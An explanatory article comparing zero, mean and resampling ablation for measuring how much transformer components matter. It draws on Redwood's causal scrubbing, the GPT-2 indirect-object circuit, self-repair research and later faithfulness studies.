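# Zero, mean and resampling ablation as measures of how much a model component matters

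## What does it mean to ablate a component, and what can be put in its place?

Ablation estimates how much one part of a neural network contributes to what the network can do. A researcher runs the network on a set of inputs, overwrites that part's output, and measures how far performance falls. Researchers use the method mostly in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations a trained network carries out, and mostly on transformers, the type of network behind current language models. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) loosely compare it to a knockout experiment in genetics, where a biologist removes a gene and looks at what goes wrong in the organism.

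Unlike a biologist, who can simply take a gene out, a researcher who ablates a transformer component has to supply a replacement for its output, because the later layers compute on whatever numbers take its place. The usual replacements are zeros, the component's average output, and its output on another, randomly chosen input. These can give very different estimates of how much the same component matters. *Causal Scrubbing*, a testing method that the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published in December 2022, uses the output from a random input because Redwood thought the other two replacements could mislead.

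### A running sum with no blank entry

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. GPT-2 small, the 2019 model on which much of this research rests, uses 768 numbers per token. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the result the residual stream. It is simply a running sum:

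residual stream = the token's starting vector + the outputs of all layers so far

Attention heads move information from one token position to another, while MLP blocks transform the information at a single position. The heads in a layer work in parallel, and Elhage and colleagues show that the layer's output equals the sum of what its heads produce separately. Each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads therefore has its own term in the sum. After the last layer, the model converts the sum into a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. A component is a part of the model whose output a researcher can overwrite, such as a head, an MLP block or a single neuron. Its activation is the vector it outputs on a given input.

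Setting a head's activation to zero removes its term from the sum, which probably explains why so many people tried this method first. But training fitted the later components to sums that included the term. They process the changed sum like any other vector, and nothing in the architecture marks it as incomplete. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) notes that a transformer has no null value for a component's output. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) similarly cautions that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state in its own zero ablations. Models trained with dropout are a partial exception, because dropout sets random activations to zero during training.

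Whatever the replacement, the result of an ablation also depends on where in the code it is applied. Software usually stacks the outputs of all the heads in a layer and multiplies the stack by one output matrix. Zeroing a head's slice before that multiplication removes only that head's contribution. After the multiplication, every number is a mixture of all the heads, so zeroing a slice removes a bit of each. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared the two methods on a copying task and found that their effects for individual heads were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057) and that their lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

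### The importance formula and four replacements

Write A(x) for the component's activation on input x, and L(x, a) for the model's loss (its error, so lower is better) on x when the researcher forces the component's output to be a. Measured importance is the ablated model's loss minus the full model's loss:

importance = E[L(X, replacement)] − E[L(X, A(X))]

Here E is an average over inputs X. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, write the common methods in this form, and they differ only in what goes into the second slot of the first term. In the table, X′ is another input drawn independently of X, and x* is a prompt chosen to go with x.

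| Method | What replaces A(x) | Loss of the ablated model |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | E[L(X, 0)] |
| Mean ablation | E[A(X′)] | E[L(X, E[A(X′)])] |
| Resampling ablation | A(X′) | E[L(X, A(X′))], over both X and X′ |
| Paired-prompt patching | A(x*) | E[L(X, A(X*))] |

Mean ablation and resampling both replace a component's activation using its activations on other inputs. Mean ablation averages those activations and runs the model with the result, whereas resampling runs the model with one real activation at a time and averages the effects.

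The order of averaging and computing the loss matters. Suppose a component outputs +1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the other half, and the loss is the squared difference between the replacement value and the component's normal output. The full model's loss is then 0. Mean ablation always substitutes 0, so the loss is always 1 and the measured importance is 1. Under resampling, half of the draws match the normal output and give a loss of 0, while the other half differ by 2 and give a loss of 4, so the measured importance is 2. With this squared loss, resampling gives twice the importance of mean ablation for every component, regardless of how its outputs are distributed. If the loss were a linear function of the activation, the two methods would agree exactly. Real networks fit neither description, so no fixed rule converts one measurement into the other.

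Zeros, means and independent draws have something in common: none of them carries any information about the input x. A paired prompt does, on purpose. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, take the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome", and overwrite activations with those from "The Louvre is in". A component that represents the landmark now holds the wrong landmark, and the answer shifts towards Paris. A component that only registers that the text is in English gets back much the same value as before, and the test gives it no importance. Paired-prompt patching therefore measures importance for one difference between two prompts. Somebody also has to devise the pairs, which Li and Janson point out may be hard or impossible for more general behaviours. (Their own proposal, optimal ablation, puts in the constant that leaves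 the loss lowest.)

Papers use the term "resample ablation" for different operations. Heimersheim and Nanda use it for patching from a chosen corrupted prompt, and so does *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, whereas Li and Janson reserve it for an independent random draw. A result about resampling in one paper may therefore not apply to another.

### A head whose output hardly changes

*A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* (Nanda, 2022) gives the standard example of zero ablation going wrong, in which an activation lies between 100 and 102 on every text. Zero ablation moves it by at least 100. Resampling moves it by at most 2, and mean ablation by at most 1 if the mean is 101.

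A component that outputs roughly 101 on every input works as a bias term, and later layers have weights that fit a sum including that constant. Zero ablation removes the constant, so the model may fail on every task, including tasks to which the component contributes nothing specific. Replacing the output with its mean, or with its value on another text, hardly changes the model's behavior.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into two parts in a way that makes this easy to see:

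A(x) = μ + δ(x)

Here μ is the mean over a reference set of inputs and δ(x) is the variation around it. Zero ablation removes both terms, mean ablation removes only δ(x), and resampling ablation keeps μ but replaces δ(x) with the variation from another input. For the head in Nanda's example, μ is huge and δ is tiny, so the head appears very important under zero ablation and almost unimportant under the other two.

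Olsson and colleagues had already raised a similar concern in March 2022. They noted that ablating a head might shift the effective bias of neurons in a later MLP block and so "break" them, even if the head had no meaningful role. Some heads do seem to act like a bias in practice. In *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers*, Bhargav and Gu (2024) trained a three-layer transformer to continue sequences in which each term is a fixed multiple of the last plus a constant. When they mean-ablated the heads in the middle layer, the model's mean squared error rose from 0.0001 to 0.0002. They concluded that the outputs of these heads depend little on the input, and the weights of the head they examined supported this. The evidence is incomplete, however, because the error did double, though from a very low base, and they gave no zero-ablation figure for comparison.

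Whether a constant head is important depends on what the person asking wants to do. An engineer who plans to delete the head and put nothing in its place needs to know that the model will collapse, which zero ablation correctly shows. It would not show that the engineer could add the head's constant output to a bias elsewhere and then delete the head with almost no effect on the model. For someone who wants to know what the head computes from the text, the answer is almost nothing, and the zero-ablation score is badly misleading. *Thinking Sparks!* uses zero ablation deliberately and interprets a large effect only as evidence that the model needs the heads under complete removal. That seems a fair use of the method. It is a mistake to infer that a head computes something the task depends on just because the model breaks without it.

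### Removing a component, or keeping only a circuit

Much of the evidence about ablation comes from one small task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". The correct answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). They scored the model by its logit difference, the logit for the correct name minus the logit for the other name. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the correct name. The correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

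The logit difference isolates the choice between the two names. Recognising that a person's name should come next raises both logits, so that effect cancels out. Because a higher score is better here, importance is the full model's score minus the ablated model's, and it can be negative. Wang and colleagues found two heads that lower the correct name's logit, and the logit difference rose when they replaced these heads' direct contributions to the output.

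Researchers can use ablation in two kinds of test. In a removal test, the researcher ablates one component or a few to see whether the model can still do a task without them. In a keep-only test, the researcher starts from a circuit, a subset of components thought to carry out the task, and ablates everything outside it to see whether the circuit is enough. The circuit's faithfulness is how closely it then reproduces the full model's behaviour.

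Passing one test does not imply passing the other. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of two components that can each do a job alone. Ablating one changes nothing, even though it was doing the job, because the other can still do it. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues ablated all the name mover heads, which copy the correct name to the output, and the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated, an effect researchers call self-repair. In the keep-only test, their circuit of 26 heads had a logit difference within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, or 87% of its performance. However, they ablated only attention heads and left every MLP block running as normal.

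*Through the Looking Glass* makes one direct comparison in which the choice of replacement matters more in a keep-only test than in a removal test. Removing the components its method picked out gave scores of 81% with zeros, 74% with means and 75% with resampling. Keeping only those components and replacing all the others preserved the model's prediction in 33%, 5% and 3% of cases respectively. This is probably because a removal test changes a few terms of the running sum, while a keep-only test changes most of them, so errors in the replacement values accumulate. The paper calls zero the least informative of the three replacements, because its higher keep-only figure has nothing to do with the circuit.

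### What researchers did before December 2022

Zero ablation came first. The survey *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) traces its use on attention heads to a 2019 study by Michel and colleagues, who removed the 144 heads of the language model BERT one at a time and found that most removals made little difference.

Olsson and colleagues also used zeros, on a much larger scale, in more than 50,000 head ablations. They studied induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the logit of whatever followed it. Their main results come from a variant they call pattern-preserving ablation. They first ran the model and saved all the attention patterns, which determine how much each head draws from each earlier position. Then they ran it again with the ablated head's output set to zero and the saved patterns in place of new ones,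 so that the ablation could not change where later heads drew their information from. In small models without MLP blocks, almost all of the improvement in prediction over the course of a text came from induction heads. For small models with MLP blocks, they called the evidence that these heads are the primary mechanism for this improvement only suggestive, partly because of the shifted-bias problem.

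Wang and colleagues tried zero ablation on the IOI task and found the results noisy. They wrote that zero is an arbitrary value and that later components might rely on the average activation as an implicit bias. They switched to mean ablation, which required choosing the inputs to average over. Every IOI sentence repeats a name, so an average over IOI sentences would still carry the information that some name occurs twice, which is a large part of what the model needs to solve the task. They therefore averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. Mean ablation removes only what varies across the averaged inputs, so the choice of inputs determines which part of a head's output counts as constant.

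By the end of 2022, Nanda had described zero ablation in his glossary as the standard way to delete an activation, and Redwood Research had described both zero and mean ablation as standard. The IOI paper, whose five authors all listed Redwood as an affiliation, appeared in November, a month before Redwood endorsed resampling.

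## Why did Redwood Research argue that zeros and means mislead?

Redwood Research had to choose a replacement because causal scrubbing, its method for testing explanations of neural networks, works entirely by swapping activations. A researcher writes down a hypothesis about how a network produces some behaviour as a diagram of simple calculations, each matched to a part of the network. The diagram determines which activations the researcher should be able to swap without changing the behaviour. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues give the example of a network that takes in several numbers. Under the hypothesis, component A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, and component C contributes nothing. If one input begins with 5 and another with 8, A's activation on either input should be able to replace its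 activation on the other. C's activation should be replaceable with its activation on any input. The algorithm works backwards from the output, makes these swaps with randomly chosen inputs, and measures the loss. A large rise in loss means the hypothesis is wrong or leaves something out.

### What it means for a component not to matter

The swap for C is resampling ablation, which Chan and colleagues defend by asking what researchers mean when they say that a component doesn't matter. They settled on the claim that its activations carry no task-relevant information about the particular input, though the behaviour may still depend on general properties of the activations, such as their usual size. The literal reading, that the network never uses the component's output, is too strong to be what people mean, because replacing that output with enormous numbers would wreck almost any network.

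Resampling fits this claim closely, and a little probability shows why. Write a for the activation and r for everything else that affects the loss, such as the correct answer and the outputs of components that don't depend on a. The two average losses then differ only in how a and r are paired:

full model: a and r come from the same input, with distribution P(a, r)

resampling: a and r come from different inputs, with distribution P(a) × P(r)

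If a is statistically independent of r, these distributions are identical and resampling does not change the average loss. Zero and mean ablation can change the loss even then, because they replace the whole distribution P(a) with a single value. Chan and colleagues object that this replaces the network under study with a slightly different one. They wanted to know whether the information in a component's output matters to the current network, not whether the network could do without the component.

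This makes resampling a good test of whether a component matters at all. But the argument doesn't show that the size of a rise in loss is a good measure of how much the component matters.

### Values that the network never produces

Redwood's first complaint about zeros and means is that they are off-distribution, meaning unlike the activations that occur on normal inputs. Even the mean can be a value that never occurs. Suppose a component outputs two numbers that always give a point on a circle of radius 1 around (5, 0), and the mean of these points is the circle's centre. Zero is even further from the real activations, at distance 4 from the nearest one. If a later layer depends on the squared distance from the centre, it received a 1 on every training input. Mean ablation gives it a 0 and zero ablation gives it a 25, and training didn't determine how the layer should respond to either.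 A resampled activation always lies on the circle, so the layer still receives a 1.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, call resampling probably the most principled choice for this reason. But resampling keeps only the component's own output normal. Suppose a second component always outputs the same point on the circle as the first, and a later layer subtracts one from the other. The difference is zero on every normal input, but it can have a length of up to 2 after one of the two is resampled. Even if the shared point has nothing to do with the task, the loss could rise, because a and r are no longer independent in the sense above. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, make the general point that any ablation can produce a combination of activations that no input could produce. Causal scrubbing reduces the problem somewhat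 by drawing a single random input for all the unimportant components that feed the same later component, so at least those activations match each other.

Rushing and Nanda also measured one way that ablation disturbs a network. Before a transformer computes its logits, a step called LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Ablating a head often shortens the stream, so the division magnifies what is left. They examined one head in Pythia-160M, a small language model, on the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most to the correct answer. The magnification appeared on 100% of these tokens with zeros, 98.75% with means and 90.66% with resampling. They recommend avoiding zero ablation, which can change the length of the stream the most, although all three replacements had similar effects for one head in GPT-2 small.

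### An irrelevant component that seems to help or harm

Redwood's next complaint is that zeros and means can change measured performance in unpredictable ways. Imagine a model that predicts a number and contains a module with no bearing on the prediction. The module's mean activation never occurs in practice, so training has not constrained the model's response to it, and it happens to raise the prediction by 0.5. (Redwood gave no figures, so these are made up.)

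| Data | Error before ablation | Squared error before | Squared error after mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model guesses too high | +0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Model guesses too low | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

The module looks useful on data where the model guesses too high, because ablating it quadruples the squared error, and harmful on data where the model guesses too low. On a balanced mixture of the two, ablation raises the average squared error from 0.25 to 0.5, so a module that does nothing still has a measured importance of 0.25. Resampling leaves the error at 0.25 in all three cases, since by assumption the module's real activations make no difference to the prediction.

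The example depends on the later layers being nonlinear. If the prediction were a linear function of the activation, substituting the mean activation would give the mean prediction, so ablating an irrelevant module this way would cause no shift. Zero ablation could still cause a shift in the linear case, because zero may be far from the mean.

Something similar happens in trained models. Rushing and Nanda zero-ablated a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M and found that the correct token's logit sometimes went up, even where the head had been raising it. No other head or MLP block comes after the last layer's heads in that model, so the increase could only come from LayerNorm magnifying everything else.

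### A backup that only responds to zero

Redwood also objected that zeros and means remove the variation in a component's output, which the network may depend on. Its example is a model with three modules, M1, M2 and M3, trained with dropout. The model normally uses M1 and M2. When dropout sets M2 to zero, it uses M3 instead and does almost as well.

In a numerical example without M1, M2 carries a signal that is +1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the other half, and the model must output this signal. M3 carries the same signal, but the model uses it only when M2 is exactly zero. These values are again illustrative, and they make M3 a perfect backup.

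| What happens to M2 | What the model outputs | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The correct signal from M2 | 0 |
| Zero or mean ablation | The correct signal from M3 | 0 |
| Resampling ablation | A signal that is wrong half the time | 2 |
| No signal from M2 or M3, so the model guesses 0 | 0 | 1 |

Zero and mean ablation are the same here because M2's mean is 0. Both give M2 an importance of 0, although the model relies on it for every answer. Resampling shows that the model uses M2, but the error of 2 is twice what the model would have if it had no signal and guessed 0. The extra error comes from the model using a false signal.

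Chan and colleagues were comfortable with a scale like this. They score a hypothesis by the percentage of loss recovered:

% loss recovered = (shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) / (shuffled loss − full model's loss) × 100

The shuffled loss is the model's loss when its outputs are paired with the wrong inputs' labels. Redwood Research points out that it is higher than the loss of a sensible guess made with no information. They chose it because they wanted to explain why the model makes the guesses it does. In the toy model the shuffled loss is 2, so resampling M2 recovers 0% of the loss, while always guessing 0 would count as recovering 50%.

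Zero ablation gives M2 a score of 0, which correctly indicates that the model could work without M2 but wrongly implies that the model doesn't use it in normal operation.

Redwood conceded that this example was somewhat unrealistic. Its case against zeros and means rests entirely on informal argument and imagined models, and it did not measure how the three replacements compare. It did apply causal scrubbing to two small trained transformers, one that checks whether parentheses balance and one that continues repeated text. But those experiments tested hypotheses about the models and assumed resampling was the right replacement.

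Researchers studying input features had already worried about off-distribution replacements. They delete pixels or words to find out which ones a network relies on. In 2019 Hooker and colleagues pointed out that accuracy might then fall because information is missing, or merely because the altered image is unlike the images the network was trained on. They retrained the network on altered images to separate the two. Hase and colleagues raised the same problem in 2021 and proposed including inputs with missing parts in training. Retraining produces a different network, so it is less useful to someone who wants to understand an existing one. Janzing and colleagues had argued in 2020 for replacing a deleted feature with values drawn from its overall distribution, regardless of the features that remain, which is close to resampling applied to inputs instead of components.

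### Do trained networks have such backups?

The toy model's backup exists because of dropout, and it stays inactive under resampling. Research on self-repair bears on both assumptions.

Wang and colleagues had suggested that dropout caused the backup heads they found in GPT-2 small. McGrath and colleagues studied a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played, and ablated one layer at a time by resampling from 15 other prompts. They then compared each layer's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that logit changes after the ablation, including the effect of any resulting changes in later layers.

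If later layers did not respond to an ablation, its direct and total effects would be about equal, but in the middle of the network the total effect was much smaller. After some ablations of an attention layer, a later attention layer added more to the answer. Late MLP blocks, which normally push the top answer's logit down, pushed it down less. At the middle layers, these two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit. Self-repair therefore doesn't need dropout, and it happens under resampling ablation.

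Rushing and Nanda looked at single heads instead of whole layers, and at ordinary training text instead of factual prompts. They define self-repair for one head as

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

For example, if a head adds 0.5 to the logit and resampling it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Averaged over a million tokens, many heads in Pythia-1B showed some self-repair, as did heads in later layers of other models. The repair was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the contribution lost through ablation, so the model did better afterward.

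LayerNorm and some neurons produce part of this repair without acting as backups in the ordinary sense. LayerNorm's magnification made up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect, though Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as a rough indication because it depends on how they filtered and capped the data. Magnifying a lead of 10 logits by just 2% adds 0.2. Another part of the repair came from neurons that partly cancel the output of earlier components. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

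Redwood was right to worry that compensation can hide a component's role. But the toy example favours resampling only because M3 ignores every value of M2 except zero, and the compensation in both studies happened under resampling. Resampling does not switch off backups, so it too can understate how much a component contributes. Rushing and Nanda think the damage to circuit discovery is limited, because a few components matter far more than the rest and would stand out even after a large reduction in their measured effect. Borderline components are more likely to be wrongly included or excluded.

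More recent work disputes whether anything switches on at all. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating parts are counterweights, which already oppose the ablated part in the intact model and simply oppose it less after the ablation. They had four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements as true or false, and pinned one or two key neurons at a series of values. They describe each value as a dose:

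dose = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here v is the inserted value, m is the midpoint between the neuron's activations on the true and false versions of a statement, and Δ is the activation on the opposite version minus the activation on the current one. A dose of +1 is normal operation, 0 removes the true-or-false signal, and −1 replaces it with the opposite signal. Of 81 later neurons and other directions, 68 had contributions that changed roughly linearly with the dose, and 52 of these were counterweights. The contribution of a backup that switches on only after a failure would instead stay flat and then jump.

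The formula also shows what each ablation does to a signal. If a neuron outputs 3 on true statements and 1 on false ones, m is 2. On a true statement, Δ is −2 and zero ablation gives a dose of −2, which pushes the neuron past its normal value for a false statement. The mean over a balanced set gives a dose of 0. Resampling from the same set gives +1 half the time, which changes nothing, and −1 the other half. On this account, some of the apparent noise in self-repair under resampling comes from which activation is drawn. In real models, mean ablation can give doses far from 0, and Ahmad and colleagues found doses of up to 5.1 in magnitude for statements where the neuron's two activations were close together.

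They studied one task in detail and ran a smaller check on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, where seven of the ten heads they could test followed the straight-line rule. All seven were counterweights. They accept that a part with almost no influence in the intact model might still start to matter after an ablation elsewhere. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe the IOI backup heads this way, as dormant. Removing three name mover heads lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backups at their original outputs lowered the logit difference by 0.57, so the backups do make up for part of the loss. But they already contributed 0.57 before any ablation, so they were not dormant, and their response grew as more name movers were removed. Both facts fit a response that is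 always present and varies in size at least as well as one that switches on.

A result from another model is harder for the counterweight account. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* reports an experiment on retrieval heads in Pythia-410M.

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), researchers removed ten of these retrieval heads one at a time. As they did, the backup response grew, and heads that normally suppress the predicted token almost stopped doing so. The researchers then cut only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to selected later heads. The suppressing heads still responded, as expected if they counterbalance the retrieval heads' output, but the backup heads hardly did. Whatever triggers the backup heads must therefore reach them by a less direct route than these connections.

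## How much does the replacement change results in trained models?

Redwood's examples were imaginary, so they don't show how often, or by how much, the choice of replacement changes results in trained models. Later experiments suggest that this depends heavily on the kind of test. When researchers remove a few components, zeros and means often give similar results, and so did resampling in the one direct comparison. But the results can differ by a large factor when researchers replace nearly everything outside a circuit.

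### Noise against swapped tokens

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested a related worry about inputs that a network never meets in training. They did not compare zero or mean ablation with resampling. They compared two ways of corrupting a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in": adding large random (Gaussian) noise to the starting vectors of the key tokens, or swapping those tokens for similar ones, as in "The Colosseum is in". They then ran the model on the corrupted prompt, put back one component's activation from the original prompt, and measured how much of the original behaviour returned:

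share restored = (patched score − corrupted score) / (original score − corrupted score)

In the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL, they used 145 pairs of prompts about facts and restored five neighbouring MLP blocks at a time. When they corrupted the prompts with noise, the effect had a clear peak around layer 16, in line with an earlier claim that the model recalls facts in its early-to-middle MLP blocks. When they swapped tokens instead, the peak almost disappeared. Across the window sizes they tried, the peak was 2 to 5 times higher with noise. For some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, swapping tokens gave the sharper peak, so they do not conclude that noise exaggerates the effect.

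One experiment on the IOI task corrupted the second mention of the repeated name, either with noise or by changing it to the other name. Head 0.10 (head 10 in the first layer) normally helps with this task by detecting that a name has occurred before. With noise, restoring the head's original output appeared to make the model worse. The noise had largely removed the head's usual attention to the first mention, probably because a head in the first layer reads the noisy vectors directly.

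The name movers' attention also differed between the swap and the noise. On normal prompts, they gave the correct name an average of 0.58 of their attention. Swapping the name produces another ordinary IOI sentence with the other name as its answer, so the pattern survived with the names' roles reversed. Under noise, the name movers gave the two names 0.26 and 0.21 of their attention. Zhang and Nanda then restored the heads that steer the name movers away from the repeated name, which brought the logit difference back to 1.04 on the scale above after a swap, but only to 0.49 after noise.

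Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and part of it may have another explanation. A swap changes only which name the sentence repeats, so restoring the heads may recover everything that was lost. Noise may also damage other information, such as the fact that the token is a name, which restoring those heads would not recover. Zhang and Nanda extend their concern, in one sentence, to any method that feeds a model's layers unusual inputs, including ablations. Their suspicion is reasonable, but it is based on experiments with noise.

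Their experiments also repair a component in a corrupted run, whereas ablation damages one in a normal run. Heimersheim and Nanda show why results from one method may not carry over to the other. Suppose a circuit works only if components A and B both work. Ablating A breaks the circuit, so ablation identifies A as important. Restoring only A in a corrupted run doesn't fix the circuit, because B is still corrupted.

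Heimersheim and Nanda recommend paired prompts over zero and mean ablation, and call mean ablation only "slightly more principled" than zero ablation. Their main reason is that a pair isolates a single difference, such as the Colosseum in one prompt and the Louvre in the other. A secondary advantage, for which they cite Redwood and others, is that activations stay closer to normal. They suggest small changes to the prompt when searching for components and a wide range of changes when testing a finished circuit.

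Zhang and Nanda missed most of the name movers when they corrupted the second mention of the repeated name, whichever corruption they used. When they corrupted the other two name positions instead, almost every variant of the method found all three name movers.

### The same circuit under different replacements

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared mean and resampling ablation by retesting published circuits. They surveyed seven earlier studies and found that no two had used exactly the same method.

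The IOI circuit's published faithfulness of 87% was measured with mean ablation. Miller and colleagues replaced the averages with activations from single sentences containing three unrelated names, and faithfulness fell (p = 0.00001). They repeated the comparison on edges, the connections between pairs of components. Replacing an edge changes the earlier component's signal to one later component but not to the others. Resampling again gave lower faithfulness, but the difference was not statistically significant.

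Another of their results helps to explain the gap. Faithfulness under mean ablation rose steadily with the number of sentences in the average. An average over one sentence is simply a resampled activation, so adding sentences turns resampling gradually into mean ablation. Take the earlier example of a component that outputs +1 or −1 with equal probability, with a squared loss. If the replacement is an average of n independent draws, then

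measured importance = 1 + 1/n

The formula gives 2 for a single draw, as under resampling, and approaches the mean-ablation value of 1 as the number of draws, n, grows. It does not apply exactly to faithfulness on the IOI task, which is not a squared loss, but faithfulness also moves toward its mean-ablation value as n grows. Wang and colleagues averaged over only about seven sentences per template, so a larger sample would probably have given a faithfulness above 87%.

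The score also depended on choices other than the replacement. Ablating edges instead of whole heads raised it substantially. The version closest to Wang and colleagues' description of the circuit had a median well above 100%, so the circuit typically preferred the correct name more strongly than the full model did. Calculating a percentage for each sentence and then averaging also gave higher figures than averaging first. Scores for individual sentences varied enormously, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent, so the average can be near 100% even if the circuit behaves quite unlike the model on many sentences.

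The choice between means and resampling mattered more for a circuit in a small model that completes Python documentation. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges, the circuit did significantly better with means than with resampling. The researchers who discovered the circuit had tested it by resampling whole heads. Miller and colleagues suggest that those researchers might have trusted it much less if they had resampled edges, or more if they had mean-ablated them.

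### An edge that carries only position

Ablation methods sometimes disagree because they test different questions, even when every measurement is correct. Miller and colleagues demonstrate this with X-Proportion, a tiny transformer whose weights were compiled from a short program rather than trained, so its algorithm is known exactly. At each position in a string of letters, it outputs the proportion of letters so far that are x. For the string y, x, z, x, w, the correct outputs are 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4.

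The attention head in the second layer uses its edge from the input only to get each token's position, which is the same for every string. Resampling replaces this information with an identical copy, so the output does not change, while zero ablation erases it and the model fails. The edge therefore belongs in the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling. A mean taken separately at each position would also preserve the information, so this form of mean ablation should give the same result as resampling.

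This difference had already distorted an evaluation. In 2023, Conmy and colleagues tested three automatic methods for finding circuits, all of which used resampling or an approximation to it. They compared the results with a list of the edges needed under zero ablation, and the methods seemed to recover the circuit imperfectly. Miller and colleagues instead used the edges needed under resampling as the correct answer, and adapted two of the methods to work on edges. All three methods then recovered the circuit perfectly.

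Miller and colleagues conclude that "the ablation partly determines the task". This seems right for X-Proportion, because whether the edge belongs in the circuit depends on whether working out positions is part of the task. The same applies to the IOI circuit. They recommend zero ablation for researchers who want to include the mechanism that determines that a name should come next, and mean ablation for those who want to take that for granted.

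However, this does not explain why the IOI circuit scored differently under mean and resampling ablation. Miller and colleagues drew both replacements from the same kind of sentence, so both keep what is constant across those sentences and remove the original sentence's names. Only a resampled activation also brings in names from another sentence.

### Removing a few heads or units

More recent studies have compared zeros and means in larger models, usually to check a main result obtained with zeros. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, 2025) studied seven models and 67 grammatical phenomena, such as agreement between subject and verb. For each phenomenon, they found the 1% of units (single numbers in the residual stream after one layer) whose activations differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They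 ablated these units and measured how often the model still assigned a higher probability to the grammatical sentence.

The drops in accuracy from zero ablation and mean ablation were almost perfectly correlated (0.988 to 0.999) in five of the models, which came from the Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral families. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2 XL. Kryvosheieva and colleagues point out that mean activations were around 0.0001 or less in the five models but often differed significantly from zero in GPT-2 XL.

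The agreement in the five models is almost automatic, because both methods inserted practically the same number. It is also weak evidence about the usual mean ablation. Kryvosheieva and colleagues describe their mean as an average over all units in all layers, which is apparently a single value for the whole model. If half of the units averaged +3 and the other half −3, this value would be 0, although each unit's own mean would be far from 0. Replacing each unit with its own mean might give quite different results.

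In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for attention heads that particular skills depend on. They zeroed random subsets of heads in Llama-3.1-8B, used regression to estimate each head's effect, and then ablated the five heads that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table shows the average fall in accuracy in both studies, in percentage points.

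| Study | What they ablated and tested | Zeros | Means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kryvosheieva and colleagues | Chosen 1% of units, grammar | 7.61 | 7.88 |
| Kryvosheieva and colleagues | Random 1% of units, grammar | 1.68 | 5.82 |
| Bair and colleagues | Five mathematics heads, GSM8K | 40.6 ± 6.8 | 36.3 ± 5.9 |
| Bair and colleagues | Five mathematics heads, arithmetic | 60.2 ± 4.3 | 55.4 ± 9.4 |
| Bair and colleagues | Five mathematics heads, general tests | 1.0 ± 0.8 | 1.0 ± 0.5 |

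For the mathematics heads, the results of zero and mean ablation differ by less than the variation between runs. This is good evidence that these heads do more than supply a constant, because mean ablation would have preserved a constant. But Bair and colleagues chose the heads for their large effect under zero ablation, so the comparison cannot show whether a search using mean ablation would have picked the same ones.

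They also found a few "universal" heads whose removal damages many skills at once. Zeroing one head in the second layer cut accuracy on GSM8K from 78.5% to about 1.5%, and the model often repeated one sentence of its reasoning. Another such head directs most of its attention to the marker at the start of the text. A head that always attends to the same marker may well produce a nearly constant output, so zero and mean ablation would be most likely to give different results on heads like this. The published comparison covers only the mathematics heads.

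In the grammar study, using means instead of zeros slightly increased the damage from ablating the chosen units but more than tripled the damage from ablating random units. The gap between the two groups shrank from 5.9 points to 2.1, so the evidence that the chosen units are special is much weaker under means. Without the random units as a control, the choice of replacement would seem to make little difference. Zeros and means were almost identical in five of the models, so most of the extra damage presumably occurred in GPT-2 XL and Gemma.

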